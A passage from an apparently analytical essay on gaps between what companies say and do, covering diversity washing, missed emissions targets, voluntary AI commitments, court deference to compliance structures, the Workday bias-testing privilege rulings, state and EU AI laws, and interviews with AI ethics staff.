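Random assignment makes it unlikely that participants' existing opinions explain these differences. But several of the samples were small, and some results only just reached statistical significance. The participants were all white, many were paid 25 or 50 cents to take part online, and their judgments had no consequences for them. In the first experiment, promoting white and minority staff equally raised a company's fairness score by 1.37 points, while the diversity statement raised it by only 0.30. Among participants who saw the unequal promotion figures, the statement's effect was too small to distinguish from chance.

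All six experiments nonetheless had results in the same direction, and Kirby, Kaiser and Major (2015) concluded in *Insidious procedures* that diversity awards can also make unfair personnel procedures look legitimate. Researchers could use the same design to study AI products by showing all participants the same unequal shortlist and telling half of them that the ranking software came with a fairness report.

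Kaiser and colleagues recommend training decision-makers to look at actual figures, such as who gets hired and promoted, but that may not be enough. The men in the second experiment had seen the shortlist, and on average they remembered it as having three or four women out of ten, whichever course they had read about. Reviewers might judge an employer's selection rates better if they did so before learning whether the employer has a fairness tool.

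## Company statements compared with company conduct

Researchers can score a company's statements and its conduct separately, then compare the scores, so that the statements do not bias their assessment of the conduct. Companies that do more usually say more, so when comparing the scores, researchers first estimate how much a company would normally say given its conduct. They treat anything well beyond that estimate as a possible sign of symbolic talk.

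Suppose employers whose software selects men and women at equal rates mention fairness ten times in an average annual report, while those with an impact ratio of about 0.7 mention it four times. An employer with a ratio of 0.7 that mentions fairness 15 times does so 11 more times than its conduct would predict. It may be covering up a poor record, but it may also have just started a programme that hasn't shown results yet, or have a lawyer who insists on long disclosures.

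### Diversity washing

Baker, Larcker and colleagues (2024) applied this method to nearly all listed US companies from 2008 to 2021 in *Diversity Washing*. They scored talk by counting words and phrases such as "diversity and inclusion" and "pay equity" in company filings to the securities regulator. They scored conduct by estimating the share of each company's American employees who were women or not white. The workforce data came from Revelio Labs, which collects online profiles and infers sex and ethnicity from names and locations. Over the period, the average number of diversity words rose about fivefold, but workforce make-up changed only modestly.

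How much companies talked about diversity was barely related to how diverse their workforces were. In Baker and colleagues' analysis, the shares of women and non-white employees explained less than 1% of the variation in the number of diversity words companies used. A company whose share of women was 16 percentage points higher used only about 3.5% more diversity words.

They then ranked all companies each year from 1 (lowest) to 100 (highest), once for talk and once for workforce diversity, and subtracted the second rank from the first. A company that ranks 80th for talk and 30th for diversity has a gap of +50. They call any company with a positive gap a "diversity washer", a harsh label that applies to about half of the sample. It includes a company that ranks 97th for talk and 95th for diversity, but not one that ranks 3rd for talk and 5th for diversity. Because the ranks are relative,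 some companies would still be washers even if every company hired more women, so the label means little unless the gap predicts something.

Baker and colleagues compared companies in the same industry and year, adjusting for market value, growth, profitability and share-price record. Washers had about 38% higher odds of a penalty for job discrimination. Such penalties occurred in only 2.6% of the yearly observations, so the difference is less than one percentage point. Washers were also more likely to have a diversity policy without a measurable target.

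The gap can also be used to test whether talking about diversity before acting on it leads companies to improve. If washers were announcing real ambitions, their workforces should have become more diverse. Instead, three years later, the share of junior employees who were women or not white was about 1.4 percentage points lower at washers than at comparable companies. For the whole workforce, the difference was only about a tenth of a point, and by the third year it was no longer statistically significant. When Baker and colleagues measured the gap separately for sex and for ethnicity, it predicted no change in either. The evidence that talk did not lead to improvement is stronger than the evidence that it led to decline.

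Outsiders nonetheless seem to have rewarded washers for what they said. Refinitiv, which rates companies on environmental, social and governance matters, scored washers about 12% higher than other companies, though at Sustainalytics, a rival agency, the difference was under 2%. Funds that invest for social purposes held about 10% more of washers' shares. This resembles the rise in share prices when companies adopted pay plans they never used.

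The gap could mislead in several ways. Online profiles overrepresent office workers, and Revelio's corrections may not fully solve this. A supermarket chain whose cashiers have no profiles could look less diverse than it is, and so appear to overclaim. The analysis adjusts for a company's market value but not its number of employees, although a company with more employees has more people who can bring a complaint. Washers also devoted more of their diversity talk to employment law, so some of that talk may have been a response to complaints, or standard legal language.

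The most serious limitation is that many of the results disappear when Baker and colleagues use company fixed effects. The study therefore shows that companies that say a lot about diversity differ from others in the same industry, but it does not establish that a company treats its staff worse when it starts saying more.

### Emissions targets that disappeared

A target with a number and a date is much easier to check than a count of diversity words. In *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025) followed 1,041 companies that had set targets to reduce their greenhouse gas emissions by 2020. The data on the targets came from CDP, an organisation that collects companies' climate disclosures. By 2021, 633 (61%) had met their targets, 88 (8.5%) had missed them, and 320 (31%) had not disclosed the outcome.

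Among companies that reported an outcome, 88% met their targets. For companies that reported no outcome but had targets for an absolute cut in emissions, Jiang and colleagues could work out the result from disclosed emissions, and 63% of those companies would have missed. If the same was true of all 320 companies with no reported outcome, about 28% of all companies in the study missed their targets, more than three times the reported figure.

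Finnair's climate target for 2020 vanished from its financial statements, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025). The airline had set two new targets, to roughly halve its emissions by 2025 and to reach net zero by 2045. Replacing a target like this can hide a failure or reflect greater ambition, and Jiang and colleagues think their 320 companies include examples of both. On average, those companies cut their emissions about as fast as the companies that met their targets. The pandemic explains little of the disappearance, because only 15% of the missing targets disappeared in 2020.

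Announcing a target had brought companies better media coverage and higher environmental ratings, but Jiang and colleagues found no significant fall in share prices, ratings or media sentiment after companies missed one. Only 26 of the 88 companies acknowledged the miss in a sustainability report. The media covered three of the misses, all at companies that had admitted them. After headlines about the failures at Kraft Heinz and FedEx, the companies' shares performed about 6% and 4% worse than expected. Two cases can't establish a pattern, but they suggest that a company may do better not to disclose a miss. In line with this, targets disappeared more often in countries where environmental disclosure was mandatory, possibly because a visible miss harms companies more there.

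Still, six in ten companies met their targets, so it is hard to dismiss corporate promises as empty. But some companies may have promised only what they already planned to do, and the emissions figures were self-reported.

Jiang and colleagues could find the missing targets because they started with a list of promises and checked on each one at its deadline. The same approach would work for an employer that promises on its careers page to publish selection rates by next June. Someone would need to save a dated copy of the page, because the employer can delete the promise before the deadline.

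### AI start-ups that paid for their principles

Evidence that AI companies have made sacrifices for their principles would count against the view that those principles are purely symbolic. For *Ethical AI Development* (2022), Bessen, Impink and Seamans surveyed AI start-ups in early 2021 and asked about such sacrifices. Of the 160 start-ups in their main analysis, 93 had a set of ethical AI principles. Because of those principles, 37 had turned down business, 33 had stopped using certain training data, and 10 had dismissed an employee. More than half of the 93 had done at least one of these.

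These steps are expensive for a company that may have fewer than a dozen staff and needs data to build its product. A start-up that wanted principles only to reassure investors could have published them and kept the customer. The start-ups that took none of these steps may still have been sincere, because they may never have faced a conflict that called for them.

The survey's weaknesses mostly make principles look more effective than they are. Only 6% of the start-ups contacted replied, and founders who are proud of their ethics were probably more willing to reply. The answers are also self-reported. Bessen and colleagues corrected for differences in age and location between those who replied and those who didn't, but couldn't correct for differences in sincerity.

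Another problem is that the question about costs applied only to companies with principles. A founder without written principles may also have refused to sell to an abusive police force. Without that comparison, it is unclear how many of the 37 refusals the principles caused. *The Cost of Ethical AI Development for AI Startups* (Bessen, Impink and Seamans, 2022), a later version of the study, compares the two groups on other actions. Start-ups with principles were more likely to offer training on unconscious bias, seek expert advice and look for more diverse training data. These steps are cheaper than losing a customer, and the comparison can't separate the effect of the principles from the effect of the kind of founder who writes them.

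Start-ups that worked with other technology firms to get data were 23 percentage points more likely to have turned down business over their principles. Those with experience of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, were 18 points more likely to have dropped training data. But Bessen and colleagues counted a company as experienced if it had deleted data to comply with the GDPR, so some founders may have credited their principles with a deletion that the law required.

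### Promises to the White House

Larger AI companies have made public promises that outsiders can check. In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on the safety, security and trustworthiness of their AI. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) breaks the commitments down into 30 yes-or-no indicators. A company received a point if its own public documents up to the end of 2024 gave enough evidence that it had done what the indicator described.

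The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, Anthropic scored 80%, and Apple scored lowest at 13%. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the September group 45%, which would fit the idea that late adoption is more symbolic. But the first group also included most of the leading developers, to whom the commitments applied more directly.

The indicator most relevant to ethics functions was whether a company "empowers" its trust and safety team. To earn the point, a company had to identify such a team and document that it had adequate resources or authority. Only Google and Inflection earned it, partly because they had made the team's assessments part of their pre-launch process. The other 14 companies may have had teams with the same powers but not written about them.

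A score of zero is hard to interpret. For example, the companies had promised to protect their model weights, the learned numbers needed to run a copy of a model. The average score on this commitment was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. Some may have had poor security, but others may have kept quiet because a published description could help a thief. Several of the 11 also developed few models of their own. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that, apart from one commitment on public reporting, the companies had never promised to publish evidence.

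The scores can overstate what companies did as well as understate it. Companies scored highest on the commitment to label AI-generated audio and images, with an average of 92%, but eight of them received full marks without making any models that generate audio or images. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for any constructive step, even when a company's other conduct conflicted with it. Meta, for example, received a point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

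Some of the promises were too vague to score reliably. Two people scored every indicator independently and agreed in 76% of cases, which is not very high, since guessing would produce agreement about half the time. They resolved their disagreements by discussion.

The scoring also lacked a baseline. A company that had run a bug bounty program since 2020 could receive a point for it without changing anything after signing. To test for decoupling, a researcher would need scores from before July 2023, and preferably scores for similar companies that never signed.

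### Transparency and safety indices

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers of large general-purpose AI models on 100 indicators of whether they disclose information such as where their training data came from or how much energy they used. The average score was 41. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

These scores depend a good deal on whether companies prepare their own reports. In the first edition, in 2023, the researchers searched for public information themselves, and the average score was 37. For the second, seven months later, they asked companies to submit reports, and the average rose to 58. Much of the rise came from information that companies made public for the first time in those reports, on about 17 indicators each. These disclosures increased transparency but did not require companies to build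 or test their models differently. In 2025, companies that prepared their own reports again scored considerably higher than those that left the researchers to gather the information.

The fall from 58 to 41 is also hard to interpret, because the researchers rewrote many of the indicators and added companies. Part of the fall did come from companies disclosing less, though. AI21 Labs published its model's energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025, even though its overall score was well above average.

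IBM's score of 95 is evidence that the company is open about how it builds its models. It is not a recommendation for IBM's fairness monitor, and no index of developers covers whether an employer that licenses the monitor ever looks at the results.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies on more than disclosure. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, asks a panel of independent experts to grade companies from A+ (4.3) to F (0). The July 2026 edition covers nine companies. Anthropic came first with a C+ (2.66), ahead of OpenAI (2.28) and Google DeepMind (2.01), according to eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

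The best grade for sharing information was a B+, while the best for existential safety (preventing catastrophes from very advanced AI) was a D+. Companies may find it easier to publish documents than to prepare for such catastrophes, or the experts may have set a higher standard for the harder task. An overall grade combines what companies disclose, plan and do, so it can't show a gap between them. eWEEK cautions that the scores do not certify how safely a model performs in use.

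The reviewers' comments on broken promises are more useful for detecting decoupling than the grades. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the reviewers concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development. Emissions targets have similarly been dropped before anyone could say they were missed. When a company openly withdraws a pledge, it is no longer decoupled from it because the formal commitment is gone. An assessor who compares only current policies with current conduct would therefore score the company as more consistent than before.

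### Word counts without conduct

A study of language alone can cover everything a company has published, but it can't show whether the company's conduct matches. In *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026) examined 424 articles that OpenAI published on its website between December 2015 and July 2025. Only 16 (3.8%) contained "ethics" or a related word. In 2024, forms of "safe" appeared 687 times, "risk" 386 times and "ethics" seven times. The article with the most uses of "ethics" announced that OpenAI had appointed a compliance officer, and the word appeared only in the title of a job he had held at Uber.

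OpenAI used ethical language more often when writing for academic readers. Of 180 research publications, 31 (17%) contained a form of the word "ethics", and two of the three that used it most had co-authors from outside the company. OpenAI had tagged 52 research articles on its website "Ethics & Safety", but only seven mentioned ethics in the text.

This is good evidence about how OpenAI presents itself and to whom. Wilfley and colleagues also conclude that they found significant "ethics washing", the use of ethical language to protect a reputation. The counts can't support that conclusion, because the study did not measure what OpenAI did. Rare use of the word "ethics" would even count against washing under Baker and colleagues' method, which classes a company as a washer only if it says a lot. Wilfley and colleagues argue that talk of "safety" has replaced talk of "ethics" as a way to protect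 OpenAI's reputation. That may be right, but testing it would require a measure of safety work, such as the number of launches that a safety review delayed.

Word counts can mislead even as a measure of what a company talks about. "Policy" appeared 143 times on OpenAI's website in 2017, but mostly in writing about reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and error in which a "policy" is the rule a system follows to choose its actions. The count therefore doesn't show an early interest in regulation. Yearly totals also depend on how many articles the company published. If it doubles its output, it will use the word "safety" about twice as often without becoming any more interested in the subject.

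### Companies that do more than they say

All these methods are designed to catch companies that overstate what they do, and they work poorly on companies that understate it. Baker and colleagues found companies that said less about diversity than their workforces would justify. These companies tended to be small and profitable, and their results were the opposite of those for companies that overstated their diversity. An AI company might run a careful bias check in its own code and never mention it, because a published disparity could help someone sue. American employers probably have more reason to stay silent now than in 2021, when Baker and colleagues' data ended, because the federal government is challenging race-conscious hiring.

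A yes-or-no score counts a promise as unkept when there is no evidence either way. Recording three results would be more accurate: evidence that the company kept the promise, evidence that it broke it, and no evidence. Suppose a company made 30 promises, and its documents show that it kept 16 and broke two. Its yes-or-no score is 53%, but if it also kept the 12 promises that the documents don't cover, the true figure is 28 out of 30, or 93%. Another company could keep 16 promises and demonstrably break the other 14, in which case its score and its true figure would both be 53%.

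The employer with the unread fairness report might say on its careers page that it monitors its hiring for bias. It would get the point for that statement in a score based on public documents, particularly if it also named the software. The facts that contradict the statement are in the access log and the hiring records, which the employer doesn't publish. Researchers can ask to see these records, and a court or regulator may be able to demand them.

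## How courts and regulators treat formal compliance structures

The sociologist Lauren Edelman argued that American judges came to accept the existence of many workplace structures as a sign that the employer prevents discrimination. A judge who accepts a fairness report in the same way may never ask for the employer's access log, though a court can demand it.

Edelman's argument starts with the vagueness of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bans discrimination in employment without telling employers how to prevent it. Employers respond by creating visible structures, such as an equal opportunity office or a grievance procedure. Personnel managers and lawyers recommend these structures to one another until most large employers have them. Employers' lawyers then cite them in court, and judges who are used to seeing them at respectable companies begin to treat them as evidence of compliance.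 Edelman calls this legal endogeneity, because the meaning of the law comes partly from the organisations it is supposed to govern.

In *Faragher v. City of Boca Raton* and *Burlington Industries v. Ellerth*, both decided in 1998, the US Supreme Court held that an employer can defend itself against some claims of harassment by a supervisor if it took reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment and the employee unreasonably failed to use the procedures it offered. The defence gave every employer a strong reason to have a complaints procedure, but whether it also gave them a reason to have a good one depends on how closely judges examine the procedure.

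### Deference in 1,024 court opinions

Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011), in *When organizations rule*, tested the theory on a random sample of 1,024 federal employment discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999. They distinguished three ways a judge might treat a compliance structure. Suppose a woman sues over harassment at a company with a grievance procedure. The judge might mention the procedure as background, or treat it as relevant to whether the company tolerated harassment. The third way, and the only one that counts as deference, is to infer from the procedure that the company did not discriminate, without asking whether anyone who used it got a fair hearing.

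Judicial deference became more common over the period. It was most likely when plaintiffs lacked clout and when the legal theory required judges to rule on something about the employer that they could not observe.

In a disparate treatment case, the plaintiff has to show that the employer meant to treat people differently. That is hard to observe directly, so a judge may take an equal opportunity policy as evidence of the employer's intent. In a disparate impact case, the plaintiff has to show that a practice excludes one group more than another, regardless of intent. Selection rates are direct evidence of that, so the judge has less need to rely on the policy.

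The federal government has stopped pursuing disparate impact cases. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to drop the theory from civil rights enforcement (Bloomberg Government, *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*). That September the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) told its staff to close every disparate impact investigation (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*). Workers can still bring these cases, but they have less leverage without a federal agency behind them.

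Krieger, Best and Edelman found in *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* (2015) that an employer was much more likely to win when judges relied uncritically on the employer's compliance structures. This doesn't prove that deference decided the cases, since judges may also cite an employer's policy when dismissing claims they would have rejected as weak anyway. The study reuses the 2011 data, so it doesn't independently confirm the earlier results.

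Many disputes settle before a court writes an opinion, so written opinions are not a representative sample. Employers whose grievance procedures were obvious shams may have settled to keep them out of court, in which case judges saw better structures than average. The sample also ends in 1999, long before employers bought ranking software. But people probably still respond to formal structures in the same way. In experiments by Kaiser and colleagues, people who learned of a company's diversity programme took discrimination claims against it less seriously.

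### Privacy programmes

Waldman (2020), in *Privacy Law's False Promise*, found the same process in privacy law, a closer parallel to AI because much of the compliance work involves software. He interviewed engineers, privacy professionals and executives at companies that sell compliance products, watched product demonstrations and read the industry's own literature. He concluded that toothless training, audits and paper trails were taking the place of protecting people's data.

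The employers in Edelman's account mostly had to build their own compliance structures, but a company can now buy one from a vendor that has already decided what the law requires. If the vendor has read the law narrowly, hundreds of customers adopt the same narrow reading. A bundled fairness report could spread such a reading by leading employers to think that preventing discrimination means producing a monthly impact ratio.

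Waldman's interviews are good evidence of how the process works. But he did not code a sample of rulings, as Edelman and colleagues did, so we can't use his interviews to estimate how often courts or regulators accept a paper trail as proof.

### Reasons for refusing credit

American lenders have had to explain their refusals for decades, so credit is a useful example of what happens to a legal duty to explain. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that turns someone down must give specific reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. Regulation B, which implements the act, includes a sample form with checkboxes for common reasons, such as "income insufficient for amount of credit requested".

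The form works well when a model uses the factors on the list, but badly when the model uses something else and the lender ticks the nearest box. In September 2023 the regulator, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, issued a circular on this practice. The Bureau explained that if an algorithm rejected someone because of their profession, a notice citing insufficient income would probably break the law. The lender has to give the real reason even if the form has no box for it.

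A circular is only guidance, and the bureau's leaders can withdraw one without changing any regulation. Lenders would still have to give specific reasons, because Congress put that duty in the act. A lender that went back to ticking the closest-fitting box would still risk breaking the law, although it might worry less about the bureau noticing.

Even an honest lender has some choice about which reasons to give. The official commentary on Regulation B lets lenders compare the applicant with all applicants or with those who only just passed. The choice of baseline can change which input looks most important, as in the earlier lending example.

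A file of completed refusal notices shows that the lender ran its explanation process, but not that the reasons it gave were true. To check, an examiner could take a refused application, change the factor named in the notice, and run the model again. If the notice gives income as the reason and no plausible income would have changed the decision, the examiner should ask what else the model was using.

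### Fairness testing in *Mobley v. Workday*

The leading American case on AI hiring has so far been mainly about who may see a vendor's fairness tests. Derek Mobley alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs through the software company Workday's hiring platform and was rejected every time. He sued Workday itself, claiming that its screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability.

On 16 May 2025 Judge Rita Lin gave preliminary approval for the age claim in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* to proceed as a collective action, which people have to opt into. Her order left Workday free to argue later that the applicants' situations were too different. More than 15,000 people have joined, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). In June 2026 she also let claims under California's employment law go ahead. Maatman and colleagues report that she reasoned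 Workday can be liable under that law for its own conduct, whether or not its customers are liable.

Workday asked the court on 10 November 2026 to break up the collective and to refuse the wider class action the plaintiffs want. The court is due to hear both requests on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminated against anyone.

Workday says in a public "AI Fact Sheet" that it tests for bias. Plaintiffs suing the company asked for the test data, code and results, and Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused the request in May 2026 (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*). She held that attorney-client privilege, which keeps legal advice confidential, covered the tests because Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to advise the company. She also held that Workday did not waive the privilege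 by advertising that the tests existed.

Judge Lin upheld the ruling on 24 June, according to *The Black Box Stays Partially Closed*, a Houston Harbaugh newsletter for defence lawyers. The newsletter emphasises that Workday had not argued in court that its tools were unbiased. If Workday made that argument, it might have to hand over the tests.

The tests let Workday tell customers that it checks for bias while keeping the results from the people suing it. The public learns that the tests take place, but not whether anyone acted on the results or whether decisions changed. Edelman's theory predicts a different benefit, that judges will take such tests as evidence of compliance with the law, but no judge has done so for Workday.

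The ruling could also affect how companies test. Houston Harbaugh advises those that want their tests to be privileged to have lawyers choose the data and define the method from the start, and to keep this testing separate from anything done for a regulator. Workday gave access to its tests only to people who needed them for legal advice. A lawyer who sees a bad result can still tell the engineers to fix the model, and may have more authority than a fairness team. But a company that follows the firm's advice too strictly could keep test results from the people who build the product.

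Workday also argues in its latest filings that the disputed features were not to blame for the plaintiffs' rejections. It points out that the plaintiffs describe the same outcome, rejection or silence, at 112 employers that had switched on one of the features and at nearly 500 that had not. This is a rough version of a switch-off test, which compares a system's decisions with a feature active and inactive, though here the feature is the screening tool itself. The evidence is weak because most applicants for most jobs are rejected or hear nothing. A tool could lower older applicants' chances from 10% to 5%, and nearly all of their accounts would still describe a rejection. A proper comparison needs selection rates by age, and Workday notes that the data obtained in the case contain no ages.

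### Texas and Colorado

Some legislatures have considered writing deference into law by protecting companies that follow a recognised framework for managing AI risks. Texas has such a provision in an act that took effect on 1 January 2026, according to IAPP's *Governor signs Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*.

Under the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149*, a defendant escapes liability if it discovers its own violation in one of several ways, including testing, feedback from others, or an internal review. Only a defendant that relies on an internal review must also substantially comply with a risk management profile from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, or with another recognised framework. Following a framework is therefore not enough on its own to avoid liability.

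This defence would not help an employer that never opens its fairness report, because that employer has discovered nothing. But it may not need the defence. The act bans using AI with intent to discriminate unlawfully, and a disparate impact is not enough by itself to show intent. The act also presumes that the defendant used reasonable care until the state shows otherwise. Only the attorney general can sue, and must first give the company 60 days to correct the violation. In the older court opinions, judges were most inclined to accept a compliance structure as evidence when the question was intent, and that pattern may carry over to the Texas act.

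It may also be hard to report a problem. The attorney general can demand information, including the measures a company uses to evaluate its system, after a consumer complains through an official website. But the act's definition of "consumer" excludes people acting in an employment context, which could prevent a rejected job applicant from filing a complaint.

Colorado, by contrast, is dropping the defence that its 2024 AI act offered to companies that followed a recognised framework and had found and cured the violation themselves. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It also states explicitly that complying with it is no defence to a claim under any other law, including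 discrimination law.

Instead, companies will have to tell people when an automated system materially influences an important decision about them, such as one about a job or a loan. If the decision goes against them, the company must give them a plain description of it and of the system's role within 30 days. They can then ask for a review by a person who is trained for the task, has authority to overrule the system, looks at the underlying evidence and "does not default to the system output".

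That definition is unusually well suited to catching decoupling, because a reviewer who approves every ranking would not meet it. But companies must provide a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The duty to explain is also weaker than the one in credit law. An employer might satisfy it with a standard paragraph on how its software ranks applications, without telling any applicants why they ranked low. The attorney general must write detailed rules, which could close this gap. Lenders can rely on a federal credit notice only if it also meets Colorado's requirements.

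Enforcement may start late because xAI, the AI developer, is challenging the law. A court has paused enforcement until 14 days after it rules on xAI's request for an injunction, LawFuel reported in June 2026. In *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), Goodwin expects businesses to keep using frameworks to demonstrate reasonable care. Edelman's process could then begin again, since a judge could come to accept these frameworks as proof, which the legislature declined to do.

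### European standards and Illinois audits

The European Union's AI Act relies more heavily on standards. It classes recruitment software as high-risk, so the provider must manage risks, examine the training data for bias and make human oversight possible. These duties are broad, and European standards bodies are writing the details. Under Article 40, a system that conforms to a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers, once the EU has published the standard's reference in its Official Journal. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not bring this presumption unless the EU lists that standard too.

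For most hiring software, the provider carries out the conformity assessment without an outside body. Authorities can still investigate a system and find that it breaks the rules, and the presumption of conformity doesn't protect an employer from discrimination claims. Much will depend on what the standards require, because a standard that only required a documented procedure for examining bias would let a provider pass without making its software any fairer.

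The Act as passed in 2024 applied these duties to hiring software from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, when the standards were running late, the European Commission proposed postponing the duties to 2 December 2027 at the latest. The Act's consolidated text shows the date currently in force.

An Illinois law signed in July 2026 will require large developers of the most advanced AI models to undergo independent audits every year from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. It is the first state law to require such audits. It covers the developers of the models and not the employers who use them, so the audits won't show whether anyone reads a fairness report. The Gujarat experiment suggests checking, when the audits begin, who chooses and pays the auditor and whether anyone repeats the auditor's tests.

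### The case for legal defences

Supporters of these defences argue that they reward companies for investing in safety and show them how to comply with the law. A small employer with no AI specialist can learn little from the phrase "reasonable care", but it can budget for the tasks in a published framework. The defences also help regulators, who can't inspect every system themselves. More than 11,500 organisations use Workday's software alone, and no attorney general's office could examine how each of them has configured it.

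I think a better argument is that without a defence, the law can punish a company for testing its software. Suppose there is a 30% chance that an employer's software breaks the law, and the fine is $200,000. The authorities catch 10% of violations at employers that never test, but 50% at employers with test results on file. An employer that doesn't test expects to pay 0.3 × 0.1 × $200,000, or $6,000. One that tests expects to pay 0.3 × 0.5 × $200,000, or $30,000, if the fine for past violations applies even after it fixes the problem. Testing therefore adds $24,000 to its expected fines, on top of the price of the test. If the law instead protects employers that discover their own violations, an employer whose test reliably finds them expects no fine, so testing saves it $6,000 in expected fines.

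The numbers are invented, but the advice to put bias testing under lawyers' control shows that the fear is real. A defence for companies that find problems might persuade some to test more openly.

This argument supports protecting companies that discover and correct a violation, as Colorado's 2024 act did. It gives much less support to protecting companies that only have a framework. A defence based on an environmental certificate, for example, would have covered plants that ignored their management systems. The Texas provision falls in between, because it depends on discovering a violation but does not itself mention correcting one.

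A legislature could ask a company that claims the defence to provide dated test results, the names of the people who received them and a record of what changed afterwards. Companies in Colorado will have some of this anyway, because they must keep records showing compliance for three years. Those records may include software versions and documentation of changes made to reduce harm. The employer in the opening case could produce 12 monthly reports but could not name anyone who received them.

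## Interviews with AI ethics staff

Twelve monthly fairness reports can show a court that an employer measured its hiring, but not whether anyone who read a bad result could have acted on it. Companies seldom put in writing whether staff have that power. Researchers have mostly learned about it by interviewing AI ethics staff, usually at the technology companies that build AI systems rather than the employers that buy them.

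*Owning Ethics* (Metcalf, Moss and boyd, 2019) argued that three beliefs common in Silicon Valley worked against the employees whom companies had put in charge of ethics: that technology can solve most problems, that talented people should be trusted to decide, and that the market should determine what gets built. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), a review of 161 studies, reports that some companies told staff to "respond to, and ideally avoid, public calamities" instead of looking for harmful biases. Under that instruction, a year without a scandal counts as a success even if the products harmed people.

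Market pressure can also make what a company says differ from what it does. For *Artificial Concepts of Artificial Intelligence*, Winecoff and Watkins (2022) interviewed 23 people at 20 early-stage start-ups. Many admitted to marketing their products with AI hype that they privately disliked, while trying to keep their technical work rigorous. An outsider who read only the marketing would have missed that their practice was more careful than their claims.

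### Launches, metrics and reorganisations

In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) looked for the everyday obstacles to AI ethics work. They contacted more than 150 people and interviewed 25, most of them current or former ethics staff at large companies. Many of the others refused because they had signed confidentiality agreements or because company lawyers advised them not to take part. The findings describe the industry around 2022.

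Most interviewees said their colleagues were friendly and wanted to help. But senior managers set launch dates to beat investors' expectations, and product managers controlled the time and money for work such as relabelling a biased dataset. Product teams often consulted the ethics staff only after training a model. Even if a company follows a policy that its ethics team reviews every product, the reviews may come too late to change much.

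The second barrier was measurement. Employees' promotions depended on figures such as revenue or monthly users, and ethics staff had no comparable figure. An intern at a company that made its money from user engagement had to show that the company would lose more by leaving harmful activity alone than by slowing it down, but he never saw strong enough evidence of this. The company's commitment to responsible AI therefore affected such decisions only if somebody could first prove that it was profitable.

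Engineers who tried fairness tools asked what score they had to reach, such as 80% or 85%, and often nobody could tell them. The question was reasonable because, unlike a launch date, a policy of "being fair" doesn't specify when a model is ready.

Frequent reorganisations were the third barrier. Ethics staff had little formal authority, so they relied on knowing the right people, and each reorganisation scattered those people. The same intern had three bosses in three months and couldn't find out which projects the company had already tried. Once the people who knew how to carry out a policy have moved, it can lapse without anyone deciding to drop it, even though it is still on the website.

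Ali and colleagues also spoke to a director outside the ethics team, who had never consulted his company's fairness staff. He said the company was well managed and fairness problems rarely came up. However, academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the business for racial bias in its algorithms. His answer is a good example of Meyer and Rowan's logic of confidence and good faith.

The 25 interviews are good evidence that the three barriers existed at some large companies, but the refusals make it hard to say what share of companies had them. People who had left in frustration may have been more willing to talk, which would make companies look worse than they were. But confidentiality agreements may have silenced people with more serious complaints.

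As a small check, the study's researchers asked ten product managers they knew at large technology companies about ethics teams. Six replied, and only one had heard of such a team at their company. Six replies are far too few for an estimate, but a product manager can't act on advice from a team they have never heard of. Any company could ask all its product managers the same question in an afternoon.

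### What gave staff influence in 2023

Ethics staff did sometimes change products. Between February and July 2023, Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer interviewed 26 people who worked on AI ethics at eight technology companies (*Minimum Viable Ethics*, 2024). The most effective argument for a change was that the law required it. One interviewee said that if a single lawyer called a change a legal requirement, it would go ahead over any executive's objections.

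Others presented ethics as product quality. A chatbot that invents facts is harder to sell, so a product team has its own reason to fix it. Crises also helped, because managers gave ethics staff more freedom during elections or after bad press. One engineer built an emergency tool to distinguish types of sensitive content, which led to a project that was not limited to emergencies.

Problems that carried no legal risk, affected few users and had not reached the newspapers rarely got attention. A product manager said there was "virtually no way" to get fairness work done if it hurt the product and there was no imminent legal threat. Some teams had moved so many people to legal compliance that they had few left for explainability. Ahlawat and colleagues call the result "minimum viable ethics", after the minimum viable product, the simplest version of a product that a company can release.

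The interviewees had much more control over measuring problems than over fixing them. Measuring a problem causes the product team little disruption, while fixing it may delay the launch or remove a feature. This fits the prediction that companies neglect ethics features most where acting on the results would be disruptive. At one company, the ethics team had built a fairness measure into the platform that engineers used to compare versions of a product, so it ran automatically, much like a bundled feature. But an interviewee cautioned that "getting it included is one thing, having people take action on it is another".

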